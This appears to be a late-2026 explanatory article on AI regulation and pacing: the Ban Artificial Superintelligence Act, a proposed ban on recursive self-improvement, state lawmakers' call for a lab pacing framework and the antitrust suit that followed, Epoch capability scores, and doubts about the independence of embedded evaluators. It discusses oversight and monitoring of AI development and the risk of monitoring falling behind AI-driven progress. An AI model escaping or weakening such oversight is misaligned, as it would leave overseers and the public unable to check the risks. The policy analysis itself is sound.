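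Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). The magazine objects that the bill would also cover systems people already use. The bill is broader than the closest proposal from a prominent insider, Jacob Coxon's temporary ban on improving capabilities.

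The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. More than 100 protesters had demanded such a ban outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke there. The narrower ban has better prospects than the full bill, partly because Amodei is also asking for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. Casar and Amodei could still disagree about how to define recursive self-improvement. A ban on full automation would change little at present, whereas a ban on any use of AI to improve AI would stop much of the labs' daily work.

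Democrats won control of the House of Representatives in November after a campaign in which many voters had turned against AI. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Congress must also decide whether a federal law would replace state laws. Amodei says it should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

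On 3 September, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The labs would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would verify it. The lawmakers wrote that this kind of coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI progress was likely to move faster than government action. They did not regard the framework as a substitute for laws.

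Companies that followed the state legislators' request could be sued, because state legislators can't exempt anyone from federal antitrust law. Fifteen days after the request, four consumers sued four AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A state can more easily impose its own safety rules on each company, since that doesn't require the companies to agree on anything.

### Whether the pace fell

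Nothing published by early December shows that AI progress slowed after the warnings. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026). OpenAI's next model roughly tied the new record about a week later.

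That September, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months, but Astra had come out only about two months before. One gap between two models is weak evidence of a faster trend, since new models often score somewhat above or below the trend. It is better evidence that progress had not slowed much by November.

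The score came three weeks before the measures of 30 November, so it can't show whether they work. It is also a weak test of earlier measures. At 14 points a year, a two-week halt like OpenAI's lowers the score by about half a point, and a six-week delay lowers it by about 1.6. Differences between successive records can easily hide effects of that size. Without the halts, the scores might have been a little higher or come a little sooner. The index covers only models that Epoch AI can test, so a company could slow its releases and speed up internally without changing the score.

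OpenAI's perplexity figures come closer to measuring what goes on inside a company, and they show a large acceleration. But the acceleration began in February, before most of the year's warnings, so it is better evidence of why staff were alarmed than of how companies responded. METR also found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without help from AI. If that is right, each week of delay now postpones nearly twice as much progress. Short delays would then be more useful to the public, but also more harmful to a company that delays alone.

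Not all the other companies have followed. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

Anthropic's measures can be tested more fairly in 2027, once its delayed model exists and both companies have added to their perplexity curves. Even then, a falling score would address only half of the staff's complaint that safety work lags behind capabilities. Lorica plans to track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether anyone is getting better at monitoring it. Fast enough improvement in monitoring would make the same pace less dangerous, but even a slower pace could be too fast if monitoring kept getting worse.

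### Whether companies should set the pace at all

Dave Karpf would object to most of these measures because companies designed them. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Karpf also points out that Amodei's worries didn't delay the sale of shares.

Karpf is most convincing about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.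 He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress shows that evaluators can publish something important about the company hosting them. But it isn't a hard test of their independence, because a company about to sell shares might be happy for investors to read that its models are improving twice as fast.

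Amodei's second essay answers part of the objection by now asking Congress to make the evaluators compulsory, let the government block dangerous training, and keep companies liable for harm. Lifland expects bitter arguments over decisions to block training but still prefers the government to have that power, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own work. Karpf could reply that Amodei is still shaping the rules, though legislators can write stricter ones, and New York's Alex Bores has shown the industry little deference.

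The other reply is that governments may not act soon enough. The state lawmakers didn't expect them to, so they asked the labs to negotiate with each other. Until a law passes, the only people who can delay a training run are the executives who planned it. If they left the decision to others now, there would be no delay, so it makes sense to welcome Anthropic's six-week delay without relying on the company to delay again.

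A law would not settle Karpf's question about pay. Bank supervisors have a legal mandate, and some still leave for better-paid jobs at the banks they inspected. The pay gap would be much larger for AI evaluators, so Congress would have to decide how much the government is willing to pay them.
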